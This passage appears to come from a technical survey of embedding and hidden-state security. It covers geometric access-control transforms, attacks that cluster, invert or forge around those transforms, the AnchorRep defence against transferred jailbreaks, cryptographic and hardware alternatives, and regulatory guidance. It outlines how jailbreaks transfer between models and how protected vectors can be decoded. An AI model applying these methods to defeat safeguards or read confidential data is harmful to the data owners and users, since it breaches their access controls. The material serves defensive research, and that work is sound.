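The transformations eliminated forbidden results in a test on a collection of medical questions and answers divided among nine policies. Without them, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. The transformations also largely preserved search quality, leaving at least 91% of the top ten results unchanged on a standard search collection.

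Such a system is also easy to misconfigure. One system's published code used an anchor so large that, with cosine similarity, rounding erased the differences between permitted documents. Access control still worked, but the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell to 2%.

The transformations did much less to keep the documents confidential. Under the formula, two stored documents with the same policy also score at least 0.5 with each other, while documents with different policies score at most 0.25, so the host can sort the database by policy without any key. Nouyep and colleagues found that a standard clustering method recovered the true groups perfectly or almost perfectly for every system, including one based on a specialised form of encryption. The same method recovered essentially none of the groups in the unprotected database. A host might therefore learn which records belong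 to a confidential project, even if it can't read them.

Someone with enough paired data could also map the stored vectors back to ordinary embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues assumed a user who conspires with the host to get pairs of original and protected embeddings. With 200 to 400 pairs, this user could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce 80% of the correct search results. This assumption is demanding, though known public documents in the database could supply the pairs.

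Longer vectors didn't make the secret rotation harder to recover. Determining a rotation of 1,024-entry vectors exactly takes about 1,024 pairs, but 400 were enough because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. In the three encoders tested, between 159 and 291 directions held 90% of the variation. A company that relies on long vectors to protect a secret rotation should therefore expect less protection than their length suggests.

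The same user could also forge queries for documents under a forbidden policy. Forging them took 500 to 1,800 pairs when each policy had its own secret transformation, and longer vectors required more. When one rotation covered all policies, 200 to 300 pairs were enough. Nouyep and colleagues suggest having the trusted server authenticate every query, changing keys regularly and limiting how many pairs anyone can collect under one key, but they did not test these measures.

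### Pushing representations apart

AnchorRep, the defence that Wertheizer and colleagues proposed against transferred jailbreaks, changes the model but leaves its hidden states readable. It trains an adapter to make the model's hidden states for harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, unchanged model (the anchor), as measured by CKA at a middle layer. The training also pushes the model toward refusing harmful prompts and limits changes to how it processes ordinary ones.

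In Mistral, the repulsion affected only harmful prompts, as intended. For these prompts, CKA with the anchor was 0.28, about half of what it was when training left out the repulsion. For harmless prompts, it was 0.97 with or without the repulsion.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested five defended models on 2,000 attacks developed on 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any of the five, compared with 36% on the undefended Mistral. On a separate set of harmful requests, the success rate across models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. People checked the apparent successes and excluded fluent answers without usable content, such as instructions for a device that doesn't exist.

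The defence reduced the models' usefulness only slightly. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 1.5 points, and the models produced no garbled answers to harmless prompts. Their refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. An earlier defence, Circuit Breakers, also stopped nearly all transferred attacks but garbled 77% of Llama 3's answers to harmless requests.

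The evidence that the repulsion itself stops transfer is much weaker. The table shows the results for Mistral when Wertheizer and colleagues changed only the strength of the repulsion.

| Strength of repulsion | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +32 points |
| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49 points |

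Transfer was just as low without repulsion, so the rest of the training was enough to prevent transfer. The measured benefit of repulsion was that the model refused fewer harmless requests, and this happened at only one of the three strengths tested. The other settings were chosen to work with that strength, so a version without repulsion might do equally well if tuned separately. A developer would also have to find the right strength for each new model.

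AnchorRep reduced the success of attacks developed directly on the defended model in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But attacks that altered the model's input vectors still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, so AnchorRep offers little protection to an operator whose users can insert vectors. It also does not protect stored data, because anyone with the defended model's weights can still compute its hidden states and compare them with stolen ones.

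### Encryption, trusted hardware and access control

Standard security measures don't depend on the geometry of embeddings, so convergence between models doesn't affect them. The measures differ mainly in whom they keep out.

| Measure | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the vectors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored files | A thief who copies the disk | The running database and whoever controls it | Low |
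| Computing on encrypted data | The provider | Whoever holds the key | Very slow for large language models |
| Trusted hardware | The provider's staff and other software | The protected program, and anyone who finds a flaw in the hardware | Special equipment and trust in its maker |
| Filtering results by permission | Users without permission | The provider, and a thief who copies the database | Permission labels for every document |
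| A separate index for each group | Users of other groups | The provider, and a thief who copies the database | More indexes to store and maintain |

Encrypting files protects stored vectors, but a database normally has to decrypt them to search them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server calculate with data it can't read, and secure multi-party computation splits the calculation among several computers so that none of them has the whole input. Both provide mathematical guarantees that rotations and learned transforms lack. Yukhimchuk and colleagues consider them impractical for large language models because they slow down every matrix multiplication. But searching a modest collection of embeddings requires far less calculation than running a language model. Nouyep and colleagues recommend considering cryptographic search when confidentiality is essential.

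Trusted hardware runs a program in a sealed part of the processor and lets the user check which program is running before sending any data. It runs at closer to normal speed, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and a good deal of software. Flaws in the hardware or software can reveal data, as can the program's timing and resource use.

Ordinary permission checks compare well with geometric access control. In tests by Nouyep and colleagues, removing forbidden documents before ranking gave the same search quality as the geometric transformations. Filtering relies on the database to apply permission labels correctly, which is a problem if the company doesn't trust the host. The transformations only partly solve this problem, because the host can still see which documents belong together.

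### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* that attackers can invert embeddings to recover significant amounts of source text. It recommends detailed access controls, strict separation between groups of users, checks on where data comes from, and search logs that no one can alter. These measures limit who can reach the vectors. The entry doesn't list noise, rotations or encryption as mitigations.

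OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August that ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth of ten risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, reports that the entry was eighth in the previous edition and that its scope hasn't changed. The lower rank doesn't show that inversion has become less dangerous, because a vote among practitioners determines three quarters of the ranking. Recorded incidents determine the rest, and if someone quietly decodes a stolen database, the incident may never be recorded.

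In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its privacy attacks include reconstructing data, inferring whether a record was in the training set, inferring properties of the data and copying a model. These correspond roughly to inversion, membership inference, attribute inference and adapter copying. The taxonomy helps describe a threat precisely, but it doesn't cover how much protection a particular database needs.

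Whether an embedding is legally personal data depends on the case. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, much depends on whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. The opinion covered models, not stored embeddings. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people.

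On that reasoning, embeddings of patient notes are hard to call anonymous if the holder can query the encoder, because Vec2Text recovered names from short clinical notes so well. A recipient without the encoder has a better argument that the embeddings are anonymous, but translation weakens it because it might let that recipient read the vectors anyway. The published translation results on medical records are still poor enough that a regulator could reasonably decide either way. A company that shares embeddings of personal records would be safer treating them as personal data and deleting them when it deletes the text.

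### What secret weights still protect

Keeping a model's weights secret protects less when a similar open model exists, but how much less depends on what the attacker wants.

Limiting queries protects embeddings more than keeping the encoder's weights secret. OpenAI doesn't publish its encoders, yet Elaasar and Lopes recovered many short texts from embeddings by training only on one encoder's outputs. An encoder that outsiders can neither run nor query is better protected, because someone who steals its embeddings then needs either leaked pairs of texts and embeddings or a translation method that works without pairs. A company that keeps its encoder private also has to make sure that its search tool doesn't return raw vectors, since that would give users query access.

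Keeping a model secret protects its hidden states better, because someone with only a similar model has to fit a map between the two models before reading them. Such a map can be accurate enough to detect a property such as tone, but no published test has shown that it can recover whole prompts from a private model. KV caches need more caution because mappers that operators build between models have exposed nearly every token, and protections such as LCGuard and KVMARK address only part of the risk.

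Keeping weights secret also makes jailbreaks harder but doesn't prevent them. In Mitra's tests on Gemma models, attacks transferred from other generations succeeded much less often than those developed directly on the target. The lower rate may still be enough for an attacker who can send many prompts.

A company that fine-tunes an open model can keep secret only what its version adds. Light fine-tuning leaves most of the geometry the same as in the public model, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues had to move their weights far from the original. If the changes are in an adapter, the company has to protect both the adapter file and the hidden states computed with it. The VeilTune experiments showed that a customer who sees those states during training can copy much of what the adapter does.
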